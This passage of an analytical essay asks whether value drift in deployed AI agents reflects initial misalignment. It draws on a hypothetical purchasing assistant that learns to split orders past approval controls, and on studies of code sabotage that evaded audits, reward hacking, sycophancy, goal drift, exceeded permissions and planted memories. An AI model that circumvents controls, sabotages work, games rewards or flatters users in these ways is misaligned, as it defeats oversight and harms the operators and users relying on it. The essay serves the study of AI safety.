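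Handfield and Bird, in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, reach a similar conclusion about people. They discuss what makes it true that someone is following one rule and not another when both fit everything the person has done so far. One proposed answer is that people have a disposition to follow the rule, which their other dispositions sometimes block. They reply that some of these interfering dispositions are relatively permanent and intrinsic to the person, so the person does not have a straightforward disposition to follow the rule.

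This principle gives step 2 its best philosophical support. If something lasting in a model's weights would lead it to abandon the company's controls whenever orders stalled, it is doubtful that the model ever had a straightforward disposition to respect them. Other philosophers reject the principle. They see no reason to deny that someone with a strong person's muscles is strong, even if some internal condition prevents heavy lifting. Even if the principle is right, it fits some models better than others. A model that changes only after a long and unusual series of notes is more like Martin's wire than a model that would change under almost any pressure.

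### Coherent and context-dependent misalignment

AI developers face this question in practice when they assess a model for release. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers Claude Mythos Preview, distinguishes two kinds of misalignment. A model is coherently misaligned if it is well described as one broadly consistent misaligned agent, with misaligned computations influencing most of what it does, though it may hide this in many situations. Misalignment is context-dependent if the model is better described as several agents, at least one of them misaligned, that different inputs bring out. The bad behaviour may appear only on rare inputs, and elsewhere the model may be, in Anthropic's words, "genuinely safe and aligned".

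Anthropic places real cases on a spectrum between the two. It suggests measuring coherence roughly by the share of all possible inputs that would bring out misaligned computations. Nobody can currently calculate this, because it would require perfectly interpreting what happens inside the model. Anthropic adds that even then, it might not be obvious whether a given piece of reasoning was misaligned.

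Anthropic considers coherent misalignment, in which many inputs bring out bad behaviour, more severe than misalignment that appears rarely. Those many inputs are more likely to include the best opportunities for serious harm. The model can also do many small harmful things that add up, or prepare in one session for something it will do in another. Coherent misalignment probably also appeared during training, and if it survived, training may have selected for behaviour that looked aligned. Misalignment that never appeared in training has not been through that selection, so it may be quite overt when it does appear. A model that rarely misbehaves can also help check other models, as long as their failures are independent.

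Coherent misalignment is also easier to find before release, because more inputs reveal it. A narrow fault may survive even hostile testing, since the model really is aligned on nearly all test inputs. Anthropic therefore treats its pre-release audit as better evidence about coherent misalignment than about narrow faults, for which it relies more on early use inside the company and on monitoring.

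The purchasing assistant shows why a fault that is narrow in this sense can still matter a great deal. Suppose only one possible context in a million contains notes that would make it split orders. By Anthropic's measure, its misalignment is almost as incoherent as possible. But the assistant reads its own notes at the start of every session, and by the third month nearly every context contains notes of this kind. The weights have not changed since release, so neither has the share of possible inputs that would bring out the behaviour, but the share of actual inputs that do so has risen from almost none to almost all. Anthropic says that context-dependent misalignment could coordinate across sessions in this way if the first bad behaviour gave the model significant control over later inputs, or if the same triggers kept recurring.

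Anthropic also trained a test model to insert bugs and flaws into code, but only after it had used the same memory file across several contexts. Anthropic had not trained it to hide this behaviour, yet the company's alignment audit missed it. Audits in three earlier exercises of this kind had found the misaligned models. Anthropic's monitoring did detect the harmful behaviour, and its tools for checking training data flagged the data used to create the model.

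It is reasonable to call this test model misaligned from the start, because its developers trained it to carry out a particular form of sabotage under a particular condition, and the memory file only had to supply that condition. Nobody taught the purchasing assistant to split orders. The company wanted much of its general readiness to learn from its notes, but the notes led it to a priority that had not been part of its training. Both systems pass their tests, fail later, and lack all-history alignment, so that term does not distinguish a specific piece of sabotage from a useful learning ability that went wrong.

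### Continuing earlier misconduct

Agents often take over work already under way. They may start from their own notes, a summary of an earlier session or another agent's half-finished code. To find out what a model does when that work contains misconduct, researchers write a record of an agent misbehaving and cut it off once the misconduct is visible. They put the record into the model's context as though it were the model's own work. The model may carry on with the misconduct, correct it or ignore it.

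An outside partner ran a test like this on an early version of Mythos Preview, using a record of AI research that contained small acts of sabotage. Anthropic reports that the model was more than twice as likely as its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, to actively continue the sabotage. Because the test supplied the initial sabotage artificially, Anthropic does not think the result applies directly to the risks it was assessing, but considered it important enough to report.

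Some researchers who work on these tests propose that resistance to continuing misconduct is a desirable safety property even if it is not part of alignment. They expect agents to work increasingly in settings where something has already gone wrong. A model that refuses to continue the misconduct limits the damage from any single failure, whatever caused it. Continuing misconduct also may not always reveal a model's values, because language models are good at playing roles and following the pattern of a conversation, and users rely on both abilities.

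If the researchers are right, step 2 overlooks the possibility that a model could have the values its developers intended and still go wrong later because it lacked another safety property. A defender of the argument can avoid this by using all-history alignment, which includes resistance to every harmful record. The narrower distinction would still be useful to developers, because teaching a model to value honesty and teaching it to stop when its own earlier work was dishonest may require different training, and a model could learn one without the other.

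Testers could probably have found the fault before release by giving a fresh copy of the purchasing assistant's model some notes about split orders, if anyone had thought to write them. Resistance to continuation would not have prevented the first split order, because there was no earlier misconduct to continue, but it might have kept order splitting from becoming a habit.

### The cost of the broadest meaning

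All-history alignment makes step 2 true, but almost no system meets that standard. In Anthropic's monitoring, Mythos Preview was dishonest about working around an obstacle, or tried to make this harder to notice, in fewer than two in a million outputs. Even one such output shows that a model lacks all-history alignment. Anthropic nevertheless describes Mythos Preview as the best-aligned model it had released. That comparison makes sense only if alignment comes in degrees, and nobody could use the word "misaligned" to choose between models if every model were simply misaligned.

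People would also fail a test that required their values to hold under all conditions. A brain injury could change almost anyone's values. We call an accountant honest today even if she might start falsifying records after twenty years in a firm where everyone else did. We would not call a cashier honest if he would steal as soon as the manager left the room, even if the manager never has. When we judge character, we therefore consider situations that have not happened, but we give more weight to common situations and mild pressures than to rare and extreme ones.

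Hájek argues that ordinary dispositions also allow for exceptions. Suppose a fragile glass has a 90% chance of breaking when struck, or has one small spot strong enough to survive a blow. Because the glass might not break, it is false that it would break if struck, but it is still fragile. He calls such dispositions "minkish". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theory by David Manley and Ryan Wasserman that requires a response in a suitable proportion of cases instead of every case, which allows one object to be more fragile than another.

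A developer could define alignment in the same way, as good conduct after a large enough proportion of possible input histories, with more weight on the likely ones. Anthropic's measure of coherence is similar but does not weight inputs by likelihood. The weighted standard is sensible, and real systems might meet it. It also makes step 2 false as a universal claim, because an aligned system would still have some histories that led it to change for the worse. If one of them occurred, the system would have drifted from a state that deserved to be called aligned.

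A defender could instead count only the input histories that a developer could reasonably foresee. Much drift would then be initial misalignment, including drift from ordinary delays in a purchasing office. But drift after a history that nobody could have foreseen would not be initial misalignment, so step 4 could no longer cover every case.

Revision alignment is less demanding than all-history alignment in one respect, since it permits occasional bad conduct and good changes of mind. Even so, hardly anyone would have it in full, because few people could be sure of keeping their values through years of hardship or indoctrination. Developers would also have to say which revisions are good, which is difficult when it is unsettled what their intended values require in a new case.

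Step 4 requires one of the broader meanings, because under the narrower ones the purchasing assistant was aligned and then drifted. If a developer calls a model aligned because it passed its tests, and later takes its drift as proof that it was never aligned, the developer has changed the meaning of "aligned".

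## Whether drift meets the definition of goal misgeneralization

Step 3 of the argument classifies drift as goal misgeneralization, in which a system that behaved well in training competently pursues an unintended goal when given new inputs. Two 2022 papers that define the term both include a condition that step 3 leaves out.

### The two definitions

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) defines goal misgeneralization for reinforcement learning, a kind of training that adjusts a program so that it earns more of a numerical reward. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent trained with a reward R is run in an environment that differs from the training environment and earns little of that reward because it "continues to act capably yet appears to optimize a different reward", R′. The paper calls R the intended objective and R′ the behavioural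 objective.

To make "appears to optimize" precise, they compare two explanations of the agent's conduct. Let τ be a trajectory, the record of what the agent did in one run. Then

p_agt(τ) = Σ_g p_agt(τ | g) η_agt(g)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

The first line gives the probability of the trajectory if it came from an agent with a goal, averaged over possible goals g. The second gives its probability if it came from a "device", a mechanism that responds to what it observes without aiming at anything, averaged over possible devices d. The η terms reflect how plausible each goal or device was beforehand. Formally, goal misgeneralization occurs if reward in the new environment is low and, on average, p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ).

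Langosco and colleagues tried this calculation on a simulated agent in a small grid. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that the agent was pursuing a goal when the agent reliably walked to where its target used to be, and 0.0674 when the agent knew only one memorized route and otherwise wandered at random. They acknowledge that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments, so nobody could run it on the purchasing assistant.

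Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, offer a definition for any learning system. A model is capable of a task in some setting if quick tuning, such as a better prompt or a little fine-tuning, would make it do the task well there. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already does the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs if, in the new setting,

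- the model is capable of achieving the intended goal,
- its behaviour is not consistent with that goal, and
- its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

Langosco and colleagues' definition does not require the model to be capable of the intended task. Neither their definition nor Shah and colleagues' requires the model to represent a goal internally, and Shah and colleagues say it need not have any "desire" to pursue one.

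Both papers also assume that the training signal was correct, the condition missing from step 3. A developer may reward a stand-in for what it wants, see good behaviour in training and then see the system fail in new conditions. Under step 3, this would be goal misgeneralization, but Langosco and colleagues call it reward misspecification. They distinguish the two by how the system scores on the reward used to train it. A system that exploits a faulty reward scores well, while one with a misgeneralized goal scores badly.

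### The CoinRun experiment

Researchers had discussed the idea for several years before Langosco and colleagues produced what they describe as the first experimental demonstrations. The best known uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points, and nothing else earns any. The researchers trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin at the right end, next to a wall.

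The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. The reward had been correct throughout, since the agent had earned points only by reaching a coin. But in training, going right had earned just as many points as going to the coin, and it was apparently easier to learn.

This behaviour would also fit the goal "go to the wall", so the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent passed through the wall all 114 times it reached it, which supports "go right". However, the network that estimated future reward during training gave its highest values to positions beside the wall. Two parts of the same system had therefore learned different wrong targets from a correct reward.

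Varying where the coin appeared in training largely solved the problem. When the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of training levels, agents pursued it far more reliably. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the level.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why a few unusual levels may not always be enough to prevent goal misgeneralization. Suppose the coin is out of place in one training level in a thousand. An agent that always goes right loses at most 10 points on that level, so its average score falls by at most 0.01. In practice, training stops short of the best possible average, so it may well produce such an agent. The paper proves that training for the highest average score permits goal misgeneralization in such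 cases. The alternative is to judge the agent by its largest shortfall from the best possible score on any level. That shortfall is 10 points however rare the level is, and the paper proves that any agent close to the optimum by this standard must avoid goal misgeneralization. For the purchasing assistant, the "levels" would have to include months of its own notes, and a developer cannot present every such history in training.

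Language models can make a similar mistake. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes training a model on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A. Every label was right, but the model learned to favour the answer's position over its content.

Drift is a change in how a system responds to the same situation. CoinRun differs because the agent does not change during the test. Its weights are fixed and its network has no memory of earlier screens, so if it saw a training screen again after a thousand test levels, it would choose among its moves with the same probabilities as before. Its behavior on the new levels reveals what it was already aiming at.

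### Loss of competence

Many failures in new conditions involve no wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) uses the term "capability misgeneralization" for cases where a system acts incompetently on unfamiliar inputs. Shah and colleagues give the example of an agent that could find its way around a three-dimensional world but got stuck near the top of the map when they turned its view upside down.

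Incompetence and a wrong goal need different fixes. Ngo and colleagues imagine a system that plans with two learned parts, one that predicts each action's results and one that scores the predicted results. Better predictions should make the system less likely to blunder. But if the scoring part is systematically wrong, better predictions could lead to worse results, because the system would plan more skilfully towards the wrong goal.

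Some of what researchers call drift is loss of competence. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) uses "state drift" to mean that a model acts on information that has since been replaced. In one test, DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed 36 of 306 questions even though it had all the evidence it needed. Two language-model judges both attributed 16 of these failures to state drift, though human annotators tended to use the label less often. The purchasing assistant would be making this kind of error if it applied last year's spending limit because it had lost track of the new one. But in the third month it split orders to stay below the current limit, which takes skill, so its conduct meets the competence condition.

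### The same-question test

A simple procedure shows whether a system's history has changed its response to a given situation, and where the change is stored. Take a fixed question q, such as what to do about a stalled order whose manager is on leave. Ask it before the history, ask it again afterwards, and ask it once more after clearing the context and memory but leaving the weights as they now are. In the notation used earlier, the three sets of answers come from

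before: p(· | z(0), q)

after: p(· | z(t), q)

cleared: p(· | z*, q)

Here z* is the later state with its context and notes cleared. If the weights are frozen, z* is identical to z(0), so the system must give its original answers, apart from sampling noise. If the system has trained online, z* contains new weights, and the answers may differ from the originals.

Because the answers are noisy, an engineer needs more than one at each stage. Suppose she asks 200 times at each stage, and the assistant proposes splitting the order in 2 answers (1%) before the history, 62 (31%) after it and 3 (1.5%) after she clears the notes. The half-point difference between the first and last rates could easily be noise, since its standard error is about 1.1 percentage points, but the 30-point rise after the history is clearly real.

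She should put the question to copies of the system, because asking the original would add the question to its history. She should also hold the tool results fixed and clear every place the system can read from, including stores it shares with other copies. A control is also useful. Dabas and colleagues compared neutral and biased memories with no memory, and counted the choices that changed for the worse relative to no memory. The neutral condition helps show whether the content of the notes matters or whether any notes would have had the same effect.

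A test for drift must also use a question that has the same correct answer before and after the history. If the company abolishes the signature rule and the assistant records this, it will rightly stop asking for signatures, so this change would not be drift.

The test can distinguish between cases that are all called "drift", but it cannot settle the larger dispute, because both sides expect the original answers to return when the weights are frozen.

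### Five cases

The table applies the test and the definitions to five cases. It assumes frozen weights except in the case of online training.

| Case | Answer after the history | Answer once cleared | Is it goal misgeneralization? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unfamiliar prompt | Usually unchanged | Original | Yes, if the system competently pursues a wrong goal, but it is not drift |
| A long conversation | May change | Original | Yes, if the system stays competent |
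| Accumulated notes | May change | Original | Sometimes, and often only if the definition is stretched |
| Online training on a faulty reward | May change | May stay changed | No, mainly reward misspecification |
| Notes planted by an attacker | May change | Original | Usually no, a security failure |

Suppose an assistant meets one unfamiliar prompt. In training, every order form had a box for the approving manager, and the assistant learned to get a signature from whoever the box named. A new supplier's form names the supplier's own salesman, and the assistant competently gets his signature and places the order. This is very close to CoinRun, because getting the box signed always meant getting the company's permission in training, but doesn't on the new form. The assistant itself hasn't changed, though, and it will still treat ordinary forms as it did before.

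Shah and colleagues found a real example of goal misgeneralization in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They gave it a prompt containing ten worked examples of arithmetic expressions, each with exactly two unknown values that it had to ask the user for. When the next expression was 6 + 2, the model asked, "What's 6?" It had apparently learned to ask at least one question before answering. It learned from the prompt, with no change to its weights.

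Running a system for longer than it ran in training, as in a long conversation, can itself be a distribution shift. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in a game where it earned points for apples and lost them when monsters caught it. Shields gave protection but earned nothing. Each training game lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In games of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on games of 100 steps did not have this problem.

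A long conversation could expose a language model's goal in the same way. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that recent agents often drift when their context includes records of weaker agents that drifted. If the system only forgets an instruction from early in the conversation, it has lost competence. In either case, a change that ends with the conversation is not value drift, which requires a lasting change.

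The definition of Shah and colleagues allows an input to be a whole history of observations, so a defender of step 3 can treat the purchasing assistant's three months of notes and today's order as one long, unfamiliar input to an unchanged model. The model also seems capable of the intended task. To check this, the engineer would leave the notes in place and add a line telling the assistant to ask for signatures. If the assistant then asked for them, it would meet the capability condition.

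The requirement of an unintended goal is harder to meet. Shah and colleagues describe such a goal in their introduction as one that agrees with the developers' specification during training, as "go right" did in CoinRun. Whether "put speed before permission" fits that description depends on whether the assistant's training included stalled orders. If it did, and the assistant always waited for the signature, then a system that put speed first would have behaved differently, and training would have shown it. Someone who still wanted to call this goal misgeneralization would need a more elaborate goal, such as "ask permission until the notes show a way round it". That goal does fit the training, but anyone can construct one like it for any later behaviour, so the term would rule nothing out. If the training contained no stalled orders, the simple goal of keeping purchases moving fits well,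 and the case resembles CoinRun. Developers could find out which is true by looking at the training data.

They would also have to establish that the training signal was correct, which can be difficult even for a well-documented model. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suspected goal misgeneralization, since the training questions were mostly innocuous and giving an informative answer would have worked well on them. But OpenAI had told the people rating answers to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness, so they might have preferred the harmful answer. One of the model's developers guessed that the ratings on such questions were noisy, and Shah and colleagues left the case unresolved.

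The Gopher example suggests another way to apply the definition, with the assistant's notes as the training data. The early notes correctly recorded that orders stalled when managers were away and that small orders needed no signature. But they did not record why the company wanted signatures, so they were compatible with both respecting the rule and getting round it. On this reading, the assistant learned the wrong lesson from accurate but incomplete information, which is a reasonable description of goal misgeneralization. But the misgeneralization would then have happened after release, whereas step 4 requires it to have been present from the start.

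Online training can produce goal misgeneralization even when the reward is correct. Shah and colleagues put an agent in small worlds where it earned points by chopping down trees and never stopped learning. Trees grew back faster when more of them were standing. At first the agent chopped so poorly that any improvement increased its reward. It then became good enough to clear nearly all the trees in most of its worlds, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. To apply their definition, Shah and colleagues count everything the agent has experienced up to a given moment as training data, so the boundary between training and deployment keeps moving forward. The agent began with a random policy that rarely chopped trees, so it would be odd to say that its overchopping was there from the start.

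Ngo and colleagues cite this result as evidence that continued training does not remove distribution shift, because the world and the system both keep changing. A key question for them is whether further training corrects the unwanted behaviour before that behaviour causes unacceptable harm or becomes hard to correct.

Drift caused by a faulty reward has a different explanation. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe Composer, a coding model that Cursor retrains on users' responses, releasing a new version as often as every five hours. The training process originally discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid command to a software tool, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it a penalty. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward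 function did not penalize it for code it had not written. Cursor noticed the fall in editing through monitoring and changed the reward.

Composer was scoring well on the reward it received, so this is misspecification by Langosco and colleagues' criterion. Clearing the conversation would not have restored the earlier behaviour, because the habit was in the weights. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that misspecification and goal misgeneralization can also occur together, when a developer specifies a goal imperfectly and the system then generalizes even that goal badly. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reviews work in which fine-tuning on a narrow topic, such as harmful advice, made models misaligned in unrelated areas. An engineer who asked only about the subject of the new training could miss such a change.

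Notes planted by an attacker count as a shift, because Langosco and colleagues include deliberate tampering with inputs among the ways that test conditions can differ from training. Suppose an attacker adds a forged memo from the finance director that abolishes the signature requirement. If the assistant has no means of detecting the forgery, it is still trying to do what the company wants, as a deceived clerk would be. The fault is in whatever allowed the attacker to write to the notes file. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) similarly treats tests of whether injected instructions change an agent's results as addressing a narrower question than goal misgeneralization.

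But an experiment by Shah and colleagues shows that bad guidance can also expose a wrong goal. Their agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and trained alongside a partner that knew the order. They then replaced the partner with one that always went the wrong way. The agent could see that it was losing points with each visit, yet it kept following and did far worse than an agent moving at random. It had learned to follow its partner instead of finding the right order. If the purchasing assistant obeyed a planted note despite clear signs that the company objected, it would make the same mistake, and its misgeneralized goal would be "do what the notes say".

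### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out to ChatGPT a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, attributes the model's "overly supportive but disingenuous" answers to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, is more detailed and more cautious about the cause. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its primary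 reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so they had probably made the shift larger.

OpenAI's tests before release had generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

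By the definitions above, this was mainly reward misspecification, because the training partly rewarded users' approval and the model became better at winning it. Some misgeneralization may also have occurred. OpenAI says the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. If most of the ratings came from lighter conversations, the model may have learned a habit that was harmless in those and kept it in conversations where it was harmful. Neither account gives enough detail about the ratings to settle this.

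The episode resembles value drift in some ways. Information from deployment changed the model's weights, and the model came to favour pleasing people over being candid with them, which nobody had intended. The same-question test would have detected the change even in a new conversation with no stored memories. OpenAI says users' stored memories sometimes made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that they did so broadly.

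But the change came from OpenAI, which chose the new reward, trained and tested a new version, and decided to release it. Pacchiardi and colleagues leave such updates out of their account of learning during use for this reason. The April version was also sycophantic from its first day, so if "the system" means that version, this was initial misalignment. If it means GPT-4o as people used it in ChatGPT from month to month, its values changed after release.

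Composer makes it harder to treat each version as a separate system. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, whereas Cursor can release several versions of Composer in a day. Cursor still tests each version before release, so these are also developer updates. But if each version counts as a new system, a programmer may use three or four systems in a day without noticing. Bad behavior that worsens over a month of updates would then count as a series of initial faults rather than as drift.

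## What experiments show about training as the source of later change

No experiment can refute step 1 of the argument, because it is nearly true by definition. Anyone who uses it to explain drift must also make testable predictions. We can measure change by asking a model the same set of questions before and after it goes through a given history. If training is the main source of later change, two differently trained models should change differently after the same history. One model should also change in similar ways after many histories, since a fault left by training should not need one particular series of events to bring it out.

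If inputs are the main source of later change, differently trained models should end up much alike after the same history, and a single model should turn out differently depending on its history. The result could also be mixed, as with the invented models A and B, where harm rose only when one particular model read one particular kind of notes.

Differences in how models change are weak evidence that training is the source of later change, since hardly anyone thinks all models respond alike. The evidence would be stronger if one model changed in similar ways after many different histories, because a developer could then predict drift from the model alone.

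Both comparisons require each model to have the same history, but an agent that keeps notes produces much of its own. Researchers therefore write the history themselves or copy one agent's record into another's context.

### Several models with the same history

In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested how well four models kept to a goal in their instructions. Each model managed an investment fund in a simulated stock market and was told either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions. It then received news articles and emails that put pressure on it to pursue the other goal, but no instruction to switch. The drift score compares the share of its budget that the model put into stocks matching its goal under this pressure with the share it put there without the pressure. A score of 0 means no drift, and 1 is the maximum.

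Across 20 random seeds per condition, agents given a plain instruction to maximise profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and those given a plain instruction to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Adding a sentence that said this was the agent's only goal lowered every model's scores.

In a harder task, the agent first pursued profits temporarily, as a means to an end, and then had to return to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases never drifted in 240 runs, though it was sometimes slow to sell its old stocks. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profits. The researchers then swapped the two models' records. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued from Sonnet's record than from its own, and Sonnet's purchases drifted for the first time when it continued from GPT-4o mini's. Most of these shifts were not statistically significant. A large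 gap between the two models remained whichever record they continued from, as we would expect if the argument is right.

*Inherited Goal Drift* repeated the work with newer models, usually with 10 seeds per experiment. Under the original pressure, the newer models showed almost no drift over 30 steps. The researchers then gave each model the record of a GPT-4o mini run that had drifted and had the model continue for 10 more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and usually drifted further. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the assigned goal. Since all the models read the same record, the difference must have come from the models or their settings.

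Differences left by training can also stay hidden until a model's history reveals them. In the memory test by Dabas and colleagues, each model made five tool calls per scenario with no memories, neutral memories and biased memories. The highest and lowest rates of degraded settings were only 0.07 apart with neutral memories but 0.45 apart with biased ones, so an evaluator who saw only the neutral condition would have thought the eight models nearly equivalent. However, even the least affected model's rate rose by 0.33. These are worst cases, because an automated process had revised each scenario in up to four attempts to produce as much drift as possible in GPT-5.2. Most of the other models drifted more than GPT-5.2 did, so the drift did not depend on a weakness specific to that model.

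Further training can make a model less responsive to stored information about a user. *DRIFTLENS* (2026) found that such information shifted models' written reasoning on open-ended questions by about 0.35 to 0.98 standard deviations, depending on the model. Two common methods of further training reduced the shift but did not eliminate it. The test covered single answers from small and medium-sized open models, so it provides little evidence about long deployments.

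Training may also set the direction of a change. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) describes programming tasks in which the agent's instructions put one value above another, such as efficiency above security. Agents broke instructions that went against security or privacy far more often than instructions that favoured those values. Arike and colleagues noticed a similar pattern while designing their pressure messages, which worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, qualities developers commonly train for.

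This supports step 1 but is a problem for step 2. An agent that ignores its instructions in order to protect private data has departed from the goal its operator gave it. Its initial values explain the departure, but its developers wanted it to have those values. A departure can therefore come from training without showing that the training was faulty.

### One model with different histories

The evidence that one model changes in similar ways after many histories is much weaker. In the experiments by Arike and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted least in the task with a temporary goal. Yet with a plain instruction to maximise profits, it and GPT-4o scored above 0.9, while Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini scored between 0.5 and 0.6. No fixed ranking of the models by susceptibility to drift fits both results. The two tasks also differed in their goals and the wording of their instructions,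 so the type of pressure may not fully explain why the results differ.

*Inherited Goal Drift* includes a second setting, a simulated hospital emergency department. The agents were told to see insured patients first but were under pressure to rank patients by severity instead. After reading a record of GPT-4o mini drifting, every model except Qwen3-235B recovered well, including the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had kept drifting in the stock market setting. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched on drifted under ordinary pressure in the hospital but not in the market. The researchers suggest that the hospital task was simpler, or that some models already leaned towards one of its goals.

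Training predicted the result fairly well for the two models at the extremes. Qwen3-235B took on the inherited drift in both settings, and GPT-5.1 resisted it in both. For the models in between, an evaluator would also need to know the task. Wording can matter too, since GPT-5-mini had trouble keeping to the goal until the researchers explicitly told it to reinvest the fund's existing holdings as well.

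How far a change carries over from one history to another also depends on the model. When Dabas and colleagues moved biased memories to scenarios that shared no telltale words with them, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 85% of its drift and GPT-5.4 kept 41%. Gemini therefore behaved more like a model with a general fault, while more of GPT-5.4's drift depended on the wording of particular memories.

Some variation is chance. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) reports how often agents exceeded their permissions, with four runs of each task. Three models drifted in more than half of their runs. On tasks where they drifted at least once, they drifted in about 83–86% of runs. If a model drifted half the time and each run were independent, that figure would be only 53%, so the higher rate suggests that something about the tasks repeatedly brought out the drift. But for a model that drifted in 85% of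 all runs, chance alone would give about 85%. Repeating the same task with the same model also cannot separate the model's contribution from the task's.

A history can include corrections as well as pressure. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, studied whether conversations pull models steadily further from a goal or settle at some level. At each turn t they measured D(t), the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the test model's probabilities for its next words and those of GPT-4.1, which served as the reference. They then fitted the equation

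D(t+1) − D(t) = a + b·D(t) + noise

A negative b means high divergence tends to fall, and the estimated resting level is −a/b. The table gives the estimates with and without reminders of the goal. They appear to come from a writing task of only eight turns, in which users kept asking for changes that conflicted with the original instructions.

| Model | b, no reminders | Level, no reminders | b, reminders | Level, reminders |
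|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −0.96 | 1.8 | −1.25 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.05 | 14.8 | −1.01 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.43 | 20.4 | −2.44 | 17.6 |

Dongre and colleagues conclude that drift levels off, that the level depends on the model, and that reminders lower it. However, the estimated level for the larger Llama model rose slightly with reminders. The differences between models fit the argument's first prediction, although GPT-4.1 was bound to show low drift because it was compared with itself.

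The fitted slopes also suggest a simpler reading, in which divergence varied randomly around a fixed average, independently of earlier turns. In that case b would be about −1, which is roughly the fitted value for the larger Llama model. That model's divergence on one turn then barely predicts its divergence on the next, so there may have been no gradual drift to level off. For the smaller Llama model with reminders, b is below −2. A process following that equation would swing more and more widely and never settle at 17.6. All of these estimates are uncertain, because eight turns give only seven changes to fit.

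The reminders had a clearer effect in simulated customer conversations about shopping and flights. Two restatements of the goal lowered the average divergence of the three models tested by 6% to 12%, and a language-model judge's ratings rose from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5. The models' weights were the same with and without reminders, so the improvement came from the inputs.

### Agents that learn from their own experience

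A deployed agent produces its own history, which experiments with copied records or invented memories don't reproduce. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) comes closer by studying agents that improve themselves as they work. It calls harmful and unintended results of this process "misevolution".

In one experiment, an agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through three rounds of software problems and wrote down the strategies that had helped. The work was not meant to teach it to do harm. The researchers then asked it to write malicious code. It refused 99.4% of the requests without the saved strategies and 54.4% with them, and the share for which it produced working malicious code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The weights did not change, so the agent's notes had brought out a readiness to comply that had rarely shown before.

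Another experiment tested seven models on 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case came with memories in which a shortcut had earned good feedback, such as a refund that pleased a customer. Without these memories, no model acted unsafely. With them, leading models including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the shortcut in more than 60% of cases, against the interests of the customer or the company. GPT-5 had the lowest rate and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest. In one case, a medical assistant suggested deep breathing to someone who had been shot. The researchers wrote the memories by hand, so the result does not show how often real work would produce them.

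They also let one agent, built on Qwen2.5-72B, accumulate memories over 100 rounds with simulated customers, and gave it the same kind of safety test every 10 rounds. Its results were stable until round 60, when they collapsed. According to the logs, between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and then linked refunds with good ratings. A defender of the argument can say that the model was always disposed to overgeneralize from a single reward. That would explain why the collapse was possible, but only the refund explains why it came after round 50. The purchasing assistant's note about small orders could have had a similar effect.

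Shao and colleagues found a different pattern in models that retrained themselves on tasks they had generated. All of the models became less safe, and the decline was gradual when the researchers tracked it over 200 training steps. Training material that contained nothing explicitly harmful could still cause this. Additional safety training raised one model's rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before it retrained itself.

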